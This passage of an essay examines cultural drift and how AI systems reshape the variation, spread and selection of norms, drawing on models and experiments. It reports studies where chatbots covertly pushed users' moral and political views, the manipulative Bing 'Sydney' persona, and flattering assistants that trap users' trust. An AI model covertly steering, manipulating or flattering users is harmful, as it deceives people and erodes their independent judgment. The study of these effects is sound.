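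A culture can survive low fertility by recruiting. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, gathered several thousand members in nineteenth-century America, almost entirely from outside, but nearly disappeared once converts stopped coming. The world's elite culture has been very good at recruiting children born outside it. Hanson's worry makes most sense if that culture recruits so successfully that few outsiders remain, or if the groups with many children learn to keep those children from leaving.

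Hanson's forecast about innovation is weaker. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* points out that the economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson relies on, says his own results are not a forecast. Boyd and Richerson, whom the essay also quotes, think that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size, and AI may do much of the work that a smaller population cannot. Even if current norms about family life are maladaptive, as Hanson argues, they may not cause civilisation to decline.

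### Whether anyone should want adaptive norms

Many people will accept that their norms are maladaptive in Hanson's sense and still see no reason to change them. Few people who support equal education for girls, for example, do so because they think it will help their culture outbreed others.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises a related difficulty. Hanson asks people to look at culture from the outside, but the losses he fears, such as less liberal societies and several centuries without much innovation, are bad mainly by modern culture's own standards. From the outside, a culture with many children replacing one with few is selection working normally. The post suggests that Hanson could drop the evolutionary theory and simply say that liberal societies are shrinking and that this is a pity.

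*Considerations on Cultural Drift* fairly answers that whatever people value about their civilisation, whether wealth, personal freedom or the rule against hitting children, they have some interest in the survival of the societies that support it. Adaptiveness is therefore necessary for keeping other good things, much as a hospital needs enough money to stay open, but we don't judge a hospital by its profits. People who value girls' education likewise have a reason to make it compatible with having children, but no reason to give it up merely because some other norm would spread faster.

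A commenter on *Abstraction Worsens Drift* asked, "What if drift is good?" People in 1500 would have been horrified to see women voting and owning land, and might have called these changes maladaptive. Hanson cannot easily dismiss this, because activists who cared about justice, and paid little attention to adaptive pressure, did much to end slavery and win votes for women. By his account, such changes count as internal drift unless they also happened to be adaptive. If drift produced some of the clearest moral improvements of the past three centuries, a return to strong selection would do some moral harm, and the fact that a norm has drifted doesn't show that it is worse.

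Drift is still unreliable, because change without feedback from selection or anything else can go badly wrong as easily as it can go well, and the people who drift will probably approve of where they end up. Those who defend the past three centuries as progress usually say that people were responding to something, such as arguments or the testimony of those who suffered. If so, the changes were not drift in the ordinary sense of aimless movement, even if selection between cultures played no part in them.

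### Selection inside a culture

Hanson may also underestimate how much a large culture can correct itself. Individuals, families, firms and congregations all try different ways of living, and others can see some of the results. Only about 15 per cent of the variation in the survey answers that Giuliano and Nunn used lies between countries rather than within them, which suggests that a large country contains plenty of disagreement about tradition.

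Even conventions can change from inside. The Chinese families who pledged not to bind their daughters' feet changed a convention without their culture dying out or losing to a rival.

But those families could see the crippled girls. Hanson is mainly concerned with harm that stays hidden from the people causing it, and a pledge can't help with that. The title of his September 2026 post, "Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift", sums up the disagreement. People inside a culture can correct a norm if its bad effects reach them soon enough and they can tell what caused them. Otherwise, they may only be able to discover the harm by comparing themselves with another group. Selection inside cultures is therefore probably enough for many norms but too weak for some, and nobody has a good list of the norms for which it is too weak.

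### Doubting both processes

Hanson's diagnosis is itself reasoning about the norms of the largest culture ever, which *Reason's Overreach* says people do badly. He can reply that he is judging the process, not the particular norms, just as a factory manager who learns that the inspectors have gone home can expect more faulty goods without knowing which ones are faulty.

This is a good reply, but it limits what Hanson can conclude. The manager has reason to be less confident in everything the factory makes, but not yet to throw out any particular item. The theory of drift similarly lowers the confidence people should have in recent norms generally. It cannot by itself show that norms about women's careers or long education are the faulty ones, so Hanson needs separate evidence for such claims. The theory also does not favour a return to older norms. Peasant customs may have passed through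 stronger selection, but they did so in conditions that have largely disappeared, and the copying model shows that past success may then be a poor guide.

Hanson's theory also gives no support to a long reflection. A worldwide body deliberating about values would be using reason where he thinks reason has the least data, and if everyone adopted its conclusions, there would be even fewer cultures to compare. His proposed repairs concern the conditions under which norms compete. Someone who accepts his diagnosis can therefore object to convened reflection as strongly as Hayek would, but cannot conclude, as Hayek's admirers often do, that people should leave things as they are.

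## How AI alters the selection of norms

Hanson's theory of drift is about cultures in which people teach, persuade and copy one another. AI systems now do some of this when they write stories, recommend what to read and advise people on how to behave. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, put the number of weekly ChatGPT users alone at about 900 million. If AI changes how norms arise and spread, even someone who admires the record of undesigned change can't assume that the record will continue.

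Some of the evidence comes from experiments on people. The rest comes from mathematical models of imaginary populations, which can show how a process might work but not whether it is happening.

### New variants, teachers and filters

In *Machine culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues divide cultural evolution into variation (which practices and ideas exist), transmission (how they pass between people) and selection (which spread). They argue that intelligent machines are changing all three.

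A good example of new variation comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo won four games out of five against the champion Lee Sedol. The program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would make its most famous move. Professional players' decisions had hardly improved since 1950, but they got much better after that match. Players copied some of the program's ideas and also began making moves that neither earlier players nor the program had made.

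People don't always keep the strategies that AI discovers. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* describes an experiment in which participants imitated an AI's better solutions, but later learners did not adopt them. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) reports a larger experiment with 30 populations, each with five generations of eight members. In half the populations, three members of the first generation were AIs. Their strategies lasted when people rarely found them on their own but could easily learn them and pass them on.

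These studies of people show that AI can add lasting variety, but they concern games and puzzles, in which some solutions plainly work better than others. A new norm about inheritance or the care of the dying has no such clear measure of success, so people might keep it because it is useful or only because it is easy to repeat.

Chatbots also change how norms are passed on, because people can now learn a custom, or an objection to it, from a system trained on the writing of millions of strangers. *Technohybridism* (2026) applies this to language. Nobody planned for "you" to displace "thou". The next such change need not be planned either, but some of the wording that people pick up will now come from machines. People and institutions still select which wording becomes normal, and on this view the process remains undesigned even with machines contributing to it.

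Selection has changed the most. Recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on shopping sites and social media, may suggest a book to one person because someone with similar taste in films enjoyed it. They also suggest whom to follow, date or work with, and so affect whom people learn from. If such a system promotes whatever holds attention, a norm can spread because people enjoy arguing about it.

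People also select how AI behaves. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, extend the 2023 framework by treating training on human ratings as cultural selection that acts on AI. Raters prefer some answers to others, and developers train the system to produce more of those. This gives people influence over what chatbots say, but raters can only reward what seems good to them at the time, so this kind of selection is poor at catching harm that appears years later.

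These changes also make the process harder to study. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) points out that researchers measure culture with the same kind of model that now helps to produce it. The paper suggests that as such models describe a culture more precisely, they become worse at predicting where it will go, and it compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The comparison to physics is only an analogy, but a convened body that used AI to forecast how a norm would develop might be relying on a tool that was also changing the norm.

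### Culture that needs people to carry it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without a sudden takeover by AI, because machines replace them in one role after another. Its argument about culture starts from a modest version of Hayek's. Ideas and practices have always needed people to carry them, so those that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. The paper calls this "a kind of guardrail" and admits it was far from perfect.

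The need for people to carry on a norm eliminated only practices so destructive that too few people remained to continue them. It did not eliminate foot-binding, because families that practiced it could still raise another generation.

The celibate Shakers reached this limit when converts stopped coming. Suppose AI systems wrote a sect's tracts, befriended lonely people and answered every doubt at any hour. A creed that ruined its followers might then keep recruiting for much longer, because its spread would no longer depend on the number or condition of its remaining followers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the old limit on harm would then no longer hold, though they do not claim that this has happened.

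They also expect AI to favour ideas that machines can easily process and pass on. Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on them, and the text became training material for later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave the same way. The case is weak evidence that a cultural pattern can spread without people, because users and journalists did most of the spreading and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent it.

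Speed is a separate danger that would remain even if AI systems produced only what people liked. Societies slowly learn to cope with novelties such as spam and addictive social media, which Kulveit and colleagues compare to developing antibodies. If AI systems can invent and test persuasive ideas much faster than before, new harmful ideas may reach people before they have learned to resist earlier ones. People in the copying model also fell behind when their surroundings changed faster than they could learn.

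*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) names the cultural part of this argument. Memetic capture happens when AI systems displace people from making, selecting, passing on and arguing about culture, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they can't tell that this has happened. Sahoo thinks the deepest change comes when AI replaces the people someone talks things over with. Unlike an AI companion, a friend who hears about a plan to leave an elderly parent alone may know the parent and may have to live with the result.

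Sahoo calls cultural loss self-concealing. Unlike the loss of a job, it can go unnoticed, because people whose values have changed judge the change by their new values. This is a real difficulty, but it applies to every change in values, including the rejection of slavery. People's approval of their new values therefore cannot show whether they were captured or learned something. It would be more informative to ask whether they still hear objections, and whether those who dislike a new norm can refuse it or leave. The same conditions determined how much an old norm's survival counted as evidence.

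Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each change makes the next one easier and meets little resistance. Jedlička thinks people will interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over it, perhaps before the most capable systems arrive. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people may decline to walk through.

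History supports Jedlička on this, and many people will probably resist AI that takes their jobs or deceives them. They have less reason to resist a companion that is kind to them. Sahoo's worry therefore still applies, but only to changes that are pleasant and that nobody in particular is trying to bring about.

### Assistants that hold people to their past values

While Kulveit and colleagues fear that culture will change too fast, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, fear that AI could make it change too slowly. In their model, each simulated person has a personal AI assistant that learns the user's values from past behaviour, acts on them and, through constant use, pulls the user back towards those earlier values.

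In a simple version, values are positions on a line. Let E be the values that would suit present conditions, V the values a person holds and M the assistant's record of them. Conditions change at a steady speed v. The person learns from experience at rate w, and the assistant pulls with strength α and updates its record at rate λ:

rate of change of V = w(E − V) + α(M − V)

rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

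After a long time all three move at speed v, with constant gaps between them. The second equation then gives v = λ(V − M), so the record trails the person by v/λ. Putting this into the first equation gives v = w(E − V) − αv/λ, and therefore

E − V = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

This is the person's adaptive lag, and it matches the formula Tomašev and colleagues derive. The first part of the formula is the lag people would have anyway, and the second part multiplies it. A strong pull does a lot of damage if the assistant's record is old, but little if the assistant keeps it up to date.

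Suppose v is 0.01 and w is 0.1, and that every assistant pulls with strength 0.3:

| Assistant | Lag |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| Updates its record quickly (λ = 0.3) | 0.2 |
| Updates its record slowly (λ = 0.05) | 0.7 |
| Updates slowly, and half of what the user learns about conditions reflects the old record | 1.6 |

The last row uses one of the paper's extensions, in which people learn about the world partly through their assistants. The units are arbitrary because nobody has measured the pull of an actual assistant.

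People in the model do not notice the problem because they decide whether to trust the assistant by how far its record is from their own values. With the slow assistant, that gap is only 0.2, while their values are 0.7 away from those that suit present conditions. At the paper's usual setting for how much a mismatch puts people off, they would keep using the assistant about 82 per cent of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and flattery makes it worse by hiding even the smaller gap.

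After a sudden change in conditions, a person in the example closes half the gap in about 7 steps without an assistant and about 40 with the slow assistant. In one of the paper's simulations, a strongly influenced population seems to be stuck for good, but the run lasts only 150 steps, and Tomašev and colleagues prove that people in the basic model always catch up eventually. So in that model they have found a long delay rather than permanent value lock-in. If conditions change again before people catch up, though, a long delay may be as bad as being stuck.

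The delay can also spread to institutions. Suppose laws and workplaces adjust towards the values people already hold, at a rate of 0.02. Conditions would change at 83 per cent of the speed set by outside forces without assistants, and at 42 per cent with the slow assistants. Because institutions have slowed down, the lag falls from 0.7 to about 0.3, which could be mistaken for an improvement. People might seem well suited to such a society, and it would be hard to see what the assistants had prevented.

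The model assumes that people should move towards values suited to present conditions. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong, such as when society is abandoning protections for human rights. The formula measures adaptive lag, which is not a loss when the change is bad. When foot-binding began to spread, for example, a device that held Chinese parents to their older values would have spared many girls.

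Tomašev and colleagues propose weakening the assistant's pull whenever a user's values fall far behind conditions, but this meets the same difficulty, because someone would have to know which values suit the conditions. Hayek thought no designer could know that, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real system would have to rely on indirect signs. Updating the record faster doesn't require this knowledge, and in the formula it brings the lag back towards 0.1, but they warn that very fast updating might make assistants unstable.

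AI companies also give their models values, as Anthropic does in a document it calls a constitution. In another extension, a fixed set of values pulls every user toward it. For example, two communities might have circumstances that suit values of +1 and −1, while the developer's values are 0. If the developer's pull is as strong as people's own learning, the communities settle at +0.5 and −0.5. They stay there as long as the pull lasts, even if they never meet.

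This is closer to the lock-in that MacAskill fears, because a fixed document is never updated as its users change, whereas a personal record eventually is. A company can revise its document or tell its models to respect different traditions, but either way a few people make deliberate choices that affect everyone's values, so the resulting change can hardly be called undesigned.

### Machines that cannot cheat

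An AI could also change which kinds of people do well. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models strangers who meet once and either cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Selfish people in the model care only about these payoffs. Conditional cooperators get an extra 3 in satisfaction when both sides cooperate, so they want to cooperate with anyone who will do the same. But nobody can tell which type a stranger is. If a share x of people are conditional cooperators and all of them cooperate, cooperating is worth 6x to each of them and defecting is worth 5x + (1 − x). Cooperating is better only if x is at least one half. Below that, everyone defects and gets 1.

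Suppose people can act through an AI that is unable to defect, and everyone can see who uses one. Conditional cooperators will cooperate with its users because they know the users will cooperate too, while selfish people will cheat the users. A conditional cooperator therefore gets 6x from using the AI, compared with 1 if everyone keeps defecting, so using it is worthwhile once x is above one sixth. The AI makes cooperation possible with far fewer cooperative people.

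If a quarter of people are conditional cooperators, 40 per cent of them adopt the restricted AI. At that point using it and not using it are equally attractive to them, counting their satisfaction. The payoffs without that satisfaction are:

| | Before the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish people | 1 | 1.40 |
| Conditional cooperators without the restricted AI | 1 | 1.20 |
| Conditional cooperators who use it | – | 0.75 |
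| All conditional cooperators, on average | 1 | 1.02 |

Cooperators gain a little and selfish people gain much more, because they can now exploit people who have restricted their own choices. Ao and Wu assume that the type with the higher payoff becomes more common over time, so the share of conditional cooperators falls, and fewer people want the restricted AI. When the share reaches one sixth, nobody uses the restricted AI, everyone defects again, and society has fewer cooperative people than at the start.

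The decline goes further when the restriction is easier to see. If people could identify the other side's AI only 80 per cent of the time, the decline would stop at about 21 per cent instead of 17, because the restricted AI would lose its appeal sooner.

If people can refuse to deal with each other, everyone, including the selfish, might use the restricted AI and turn away anyone who did not. All of them would get 3, and neither type would spread at the other's expense. The Chinese pledge against foot-binding worked similarly, since members did not let their sons marry women with bound feet. But Ao and Wu also find outcomes in which selfish people still do better even though people can refuse. A right to refuse makes the good outcome possible, but people still have to coordinate on it.

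These results come only from a model, and nobody has observed AI making a population less cooperative. The model also has no competing groups. Average payoffs rise at first from 1 to about 1.3, so Hayek might expect a society with such AI to prosper and others to copy it. The copying would help only if it happened before the cooperators declined.

Han and colleagues also describe contrary findings. In some models, a few machines that always cooperate are enough to sustain cooperation. In experiments where people played repeatedly, a few committed cooperators had a similar effect on players who might otherwise have defected. People who meet again can reward and punish each other, which Ao and Wu's strangers cannot do. Ao and Wu's warning therefore applies best to one-time dealings between strangers, where Hayek thought commercial morals mattered most.

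### How far chatbots move people

Teng and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can change moral judgments. They recruited 53 people in Hong Kong, with an average age of about 23, and asked them to rate from 1 to 9 how wrong various acts were. In one scenario, a manager promoted a relative who had performed badly. Each participant then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change the rating. The chatbot argued for a more lenient view if the participant's rating was above 5 and for a stricter one if it was below 5. In the control condition, a different chatbot talked about other matters. After about two weeks, 47 of the participants rated the scenarios again.

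| Average rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Control conversations (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The immediate shifts were large, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) of about 1.6 towards strictness and 0.8 towards leniency. Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice the manipulation, because they found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is an indirect test, since people can find someone convincing while knowing that they are being persuaded.

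A more serious weakness of the design is that people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a less extreme one next time, whatever happens in between. Because the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, chance alone would produce some movement in the right direction. The control group's average would largely hide this effect, because falls from high first ratings and rises from low ones cancel out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this explanation out, but a version in which the chatbot sometimes argued away from the middle would be more persuasive. They also measured judgments about the scenarios that people had just discussed, and views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed little, so "moral values" in the title is rather broader than what the experiment showed.

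Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a much larger test in ordinary use. They built a chatbot, gave American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject was relevant to the conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of these also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

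Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, these shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

Covert persuasion failed partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Even among users who encountered the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a proper discussion. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers.

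The two experiments are more consistent than their titles suggest. Teng and colleagues' chatbot hid its aim, but participants had come to discuss the act in question, much as people did in the open conversation about basic income. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to praise it. Their opinion of it rose by 0.17 standard deviations and was still 0.10 higher three weeks later. People seem to change their minds when they discuss a subject at some length, and hardly at all when a chatbot slips it into a conversation about something else.

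This is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change people's political views by altering a chatbot's instructions, but it is less reassuring about morals. Few people ask a chatbot about basic income, but someone who asks whether to forgive a brother or report a colleague has already raised a moral question, so the chatbot can give moral advice without steering the conversation there. These experiments did not measure how often people ask such questions or how the advice affects them over several years.

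Neither experiment tested the mechanism in Tomašev and colleagues' model, because the chatbots argued against people's views, whereas the model's assistants reinforce them. To test the model, researchers would have to follow people whose circumstances were changing, such as new parents or migrants, and see whether those with a personalised assistant revised their values more slowly than those without.

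### What AI could add

A defender of undesigned change can reasonably welcome much of this. Hanson complains that the world has too few cultures left to compare, and AI could supply new ideas about how to live, as it supplied new moves in Go. It might also help people learn the effects of a practice sooner. No mother could compare thousands of families to trace the slow harm from badly processed manioc, but a system that could do so might have detected the harm much earlier, and people would still have decided what to do about it.

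AI could also help small communities. Kulveit and colleagues observe that modern technology has helped Indigenous peoples in North America make more elaborate traditional art, share cultural knowledge more widely and strengthen ties between tribes. They use this to illustrate how human culture in general could flourish while losing influence over the society around it. But for a small community that already has little influence, such flourishing would be a clear gain. An assistant that spoke a minority language and told its stories could give a city child some of what grandparents used to provide.

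In Tomašev and colleagues' model, the pull towards past values also protects members of a small community from the culture around them, but only for a while. If conditions stop changing, the assistant's record catches up with the user's current values and the pull disappears, so the community ends up as close to its neighbours as it would have been without AI. But it gets there more slowly, and the extra time could allow its members to decide what they want to keep.

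In another version of the model, two people who never meet have assistants that learn from each other's output. The assistants become alike faster than they adapt to their users, and they draw the two people's values together. A thousand communities, each with its own assistant, might therefore supply less variety than they seem to if all the assistants had learned from one another.

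## Whether AI could gather the knowledge that traditions hold

The third premise in the case for undesigned change is that no convened body could gather or reconstruct the knowledge contained in norms. When Hayek and Oakeshott were writing, such a body could learn only what people told it or wrote down, and clerks had to read it all. AI systems can read far more than clerks could, and can learn some skills from recordings of people at work.

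The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that this weakens Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the people on the spot. Their model is about firms, but it isolates the kind of knowledge his case depends on.

### Two cafés and a headquarters

A café chain has a headquarters and two local managers, who each know what their neighbours like to eat. The ovens in each café earn nothing without that knowledge. The three parties first agree who will own the ovens. Each then decides how much effort to put into the business, for example by learning local tastes. No contract can specify that effort in advance. Later they divide the profits.

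Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the joint gains using the Shapley value, a standard formula for sharing them. It pays each party what it adds on arrival, averaged over the six orders in which headquarters and the two managers could arrive. A manager arrives last in a third of the orders, second, after headquarters, in a sixth, and before headquarters in half. The managers can't do business together without headquarters, so when a manager arrives before headquarters, she adds only what she could earn alone.

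Let v be what a little more effort by a manager adds when she works with headquarters and only her own ovens. Local autonomy, α, is the share of v (from 0 to 1) that she could produce alone if she owned the ovens. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor (at least 1) by which v grows when headquarters directs both sets of ovens together.

Suppose first that headquarters can use everything the managers know. When all three parties are present, a manager's effort adds the same amount whoever owns the ovens, so only the other orders matter. In those, her reward for extra effort is

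λv/6 if headquarters owns the ovens

v/6 + αv/2 if she owns them

The first is larger when

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters also has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the ovens, so above this threshold central ownership is sure to produce more. The coordination gain would have to exceed 1.6 if a manager could produce a fifth of v alone, and 4 if she could produce all of it alone. Central ownership may still produce more below the threshold if headquarters' effort matters enough.

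Now suppose that only the manager can use what she knows. When headquarters bargains with one manager, the other café's ovens are worthless to them both, because neither knows how to run that café. The coordination gain drops out, and the manager's reward becomes

v/6 if headquarters owns the ovens

v/6 + αv/2 if she owns them

Headquarters has the same reason to invest either way, so the chain does better if each manager owns her ovens, provided she can produce something alone. This holds however large λ is. Hayek reached the same conclusion, which in the model depends entirely on knowledge that nobody else can use.

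### How AI shifts the balance

If AI turns a manager's knowledge into something headquarters can own and copy, the first condition applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think this is already happening. Software makes old records searchable, and AI systems extract know-how from transcripts, vehicle data and recordings of experts' eye movements, and find patterns no person had noticed. A shopkeeper used to know best which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts in Bentonville can now learn this from sales data.

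Headquarters also has to be able to process what it collects. With N cafés, of which it can process K, central ownership is sure to do better when

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, this gives:

| Cafés headquarters can process | Coordination gain needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | more than 12.0 |
| 50 | more than 2.4 |
| 100 | more than 1.2 |

So AI can favour central control just by reading more, even if the benefits of coordination stay the same.

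Some of the evidence is older than modern AI. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie chain installed a system that told each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said a manager's job was to carry out the plan rather than make it. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central staff decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today. Other studies find that firms that invest more in information technology grow larger.

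These facts fit the theory, but a large market share doesn't show that headquarters makes the local decisions, since a chain can also grow by buying more cheaply. The cookie system is better evidence, though baking cookies is highly standardised work. In a 2025 trial, Anthropic let a model run a small online shop, and the shop didn't make a profit.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that favour local control. People may still be better at reading a face or handling a rare case, and some tastes are too unusual to predict. A rover on Mars has to act on its own because signals take minutes to arrive. Laws may require a human decision, and many people would want a human judge even if a machine judged equally well. Local control may also do better in turbulent times. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

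In their model, knowledge can also flow outwards. If AI gives every café the expertise of headquarters, managers may be able to run cafés they could not have run before. They think strong links between the cafés would still favour the centre. But sharing knowledge this way matters more for norms than for cafés, because a village could learn from an AI adviser how a hundred other villages had handled land sales, without any commission taking charge.

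### From cafés to norms

The model's two quantities, local autonomy and coordination gain, help in thinking about norms. Driving on the right is worth little unless everyone does it, so its local autonomy is close to zero and its coordination gain is large. The village's rule against selling land to outsiders protects families in a bad harvest whether or not the next village has the same rule, so its local autonomy is high and its coordination gain is small. Under the formula, a commission would have little reason to take that decision away from the villagers even if it knew everything they knew.

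But the formula adds up profits, which everyone in the café chain wants, even if headquarters and the managers disagree about how to divide them. If one village cares most about keeping land in the family and another about letting young people leave, the villages have no common total for a headquarters to increase. So nobody can use the threshold of 1 + 3α to decide whose values should prevail.

The distinction between knowledge that others can use and knowledge they can't does carry over, because people can turn the second kind into the first. Chemists did this for manioc when they measured how much cyanide the processing removes, and AI could do it for many more customs. For facts about what a practice does, the third premise is now much weaker than it was in 1945.

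Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that people who lose control of decisions have less reason to develop their own knowledge, and that whoever gains control may acquire political power with it. The warning applies to traditions too. If parents expected a central system to tell them how to raise children, they might stop noticing what the system would need to learn from them.

Hayek's defenders have four replies to the claim that AI could gather what people know. Some apply to any use of AI in moral reflection, and others only to its use by a body with power.

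### Knowledge that comes from living with a choice

The Cosmos Institute teaches and funds technologists interested in philosophy. Its essay *AI won’t fix central planning* responds to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig by arguing that much economic knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. People came to want one partly because they could see and use it, so a larger survey would not have found the demand. Acemoglu (2023) similarly stresses that in Hayek's account markets discover, or even produce, new information.

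The Walkman example does not settle whether AI could gather this knowledge. Morita guessed right before anyone had bought a Walkman, because he had seen people carry large stereos to the beach. An AI system that had watched the same people might have guessed right too. Other products must have failed after someone ignored the surveys, but those cases get less attention. Still, neither Morita nor an AI system could have been sure of the guess until the Walkman sold.

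The same essay borrows a story from the economist Israel Kirzner. A mother pays five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child, then sees that it is only some marbles in a clear container, which she could have put together at home for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but had never thought of acting on them. Kirzner concludes that collecting facts is not enough, but this mother needed a suggestion, which AI systems are quite good at providing.

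The argument works better for values. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, the Oxford philosopher Koralus (2025) says that people partly discover their values by making decisions. Someone who has to choose between a job abroad and looking after her father may have no settled ranking of the two. She works out which matters more to her by choosing, and may change her mind after living with the choice for a year, so a survey taken beforehand could not contain that knowledge.

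Koralus also thinks people's ability to keep learning is worth more than what they have learned so far. For example, many employers used to promise a fixed pension, so workers hardly had to plan. He suggests this left them less able to adapt when the rules changed. Enrolling everyone in a savings plan by default may help them today but leave them just as unprepared for the next change. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements, and people who never enrolled would also have been unprepared for old age.

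If AI could simulate the result of a new norm, nobody would have to live through it to find out. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) describes Sunstein's view that AI is unlikely to predict accurately how a system will turn out when its parts influence one another. He draws on a 1964 essay in which Hayek called such prediction impossible in sufficiently complex cases. A norm spreading through a population is such a system. Still, a rough forecast can be useful, and people who follow a custom can't foresee its results either.

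This first reply therefore rules out working out good norms by reasoning alone. It still allows an organization to collect what people have learned by living in different ways, including most of the knowledge in an old tradition, which earlier generations gained through hardship.

### Answers that change when something depends on them

People also behave differently once they know how others will use what they reveal. Koralus notes that firms already sell services that help companies appear in ChatGPT's answers, as they did for search engines. If one central system advised everyone by the same criteria, the reward for exploiting those criteria would be enormous. The Cosmos Institute essay argues more broadly that "there is no fixed economy waiting to be measured," because people see their situation differently when a planner observes them and intervenes.

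Suppose an AI system finds that village families with large grain stores rarely lose their land in a bad harvest. The commission decides that any family with a large store may sell land to outsiders. Families who want to sell then borrow grain for the week of the inspection. A full store was a good sign of prudence only while permission to sell did not depend on it. The system could learn to detect borrowed grain, but the families would look for another way to pass the inspection.

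Custom has a version of this problem, since neighbours reward people for seeming to conform, and those who disagree learn to keep quiet. But deceiving a village affects only that village, while a trick that fools a central system can be used everywhere the system operates.

How much people distort their answers probably depends on what the body can do to them. Families have little reason to borrow grain if a commission only publishes its findings and leaves villages to use them, but they have a strong reason if it can forbid a sale. This reply is therefore a serious objection to a long reflection that can enforce its conclusions, but a modest one to a reflection that only advises.

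### What people said and what they did

AI systems trained on text learn mostly from what people chose to write. A system trained on interviews with the cooks who called the wood ash in their maize unnecessary would conclude that families could leave it out. If the system had instead watched the cooks and read their families' medical records, it might conclude that they needed it.

Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* says that knowledge people can put into words is only "the crest of the wave", and that the rest lies in habits which no authority, human or AI, could gather. The later essay gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong while a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She responds all at once to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how the meeting differs from earlier ones. A bank training an AI on such meetings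 might record the transcript, the accounts and whether he repaid, but leave out the handshake and the pauses. Deciding what to record already uses the judgment the bank hopes to copy.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig can answer that sensors record much more than text does, and that driving was once a standard example of a skill nobody could write down. The Cosmos Institute essay accepts that cars now drive themselves, but says a bank manager has to interpret people, whereas a car only has to avoid them. The difference is real, but nobody has shown that it limits what AI can do. A reader who commented on the essay observed that predictions that AI "excels at X, but falters at Y" have a poor record over the past decade. The reader also thought the essay showed why a wholly planned economy was unlikely, but not why society could not become far more centralised.

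Enslaved people in Aristotle's Athens and most Chinese women with bound feet left little or no writing, and nobody can interview them now. An AI system trained on the surviving texts learns about slavery and foot-binding largely from people who gained from them, and more data will not fix this gap. The system could interview people whom present customs harm, but it would have to seek them out.

If AI did pick up a community's unwritten know-how from recordings, it would hold that knowledge as a vast set of numbers that nobody can read as rules. The convened body could ask the AI what the villagers would think of a particular sale, and might get a good answer, but it would still not have a statement of what the villagers know. Oakeshott could accept all this and still claim that people can't put practical knowledge fully into words, but he could no longer infer that the knowledge has to stay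 in the village.

### What is worth wanting

A body that knew everyone's preferences perfectly would still have to decide what to do about them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) explains why a list of preferences cannot settle this. A preference ranking records that someone puts career before family, but not whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others. It treats an addict's choice to keep scrolling like any other choice. When a society turns against slavery, its rankings change, but they don't show that the change was an improvement.

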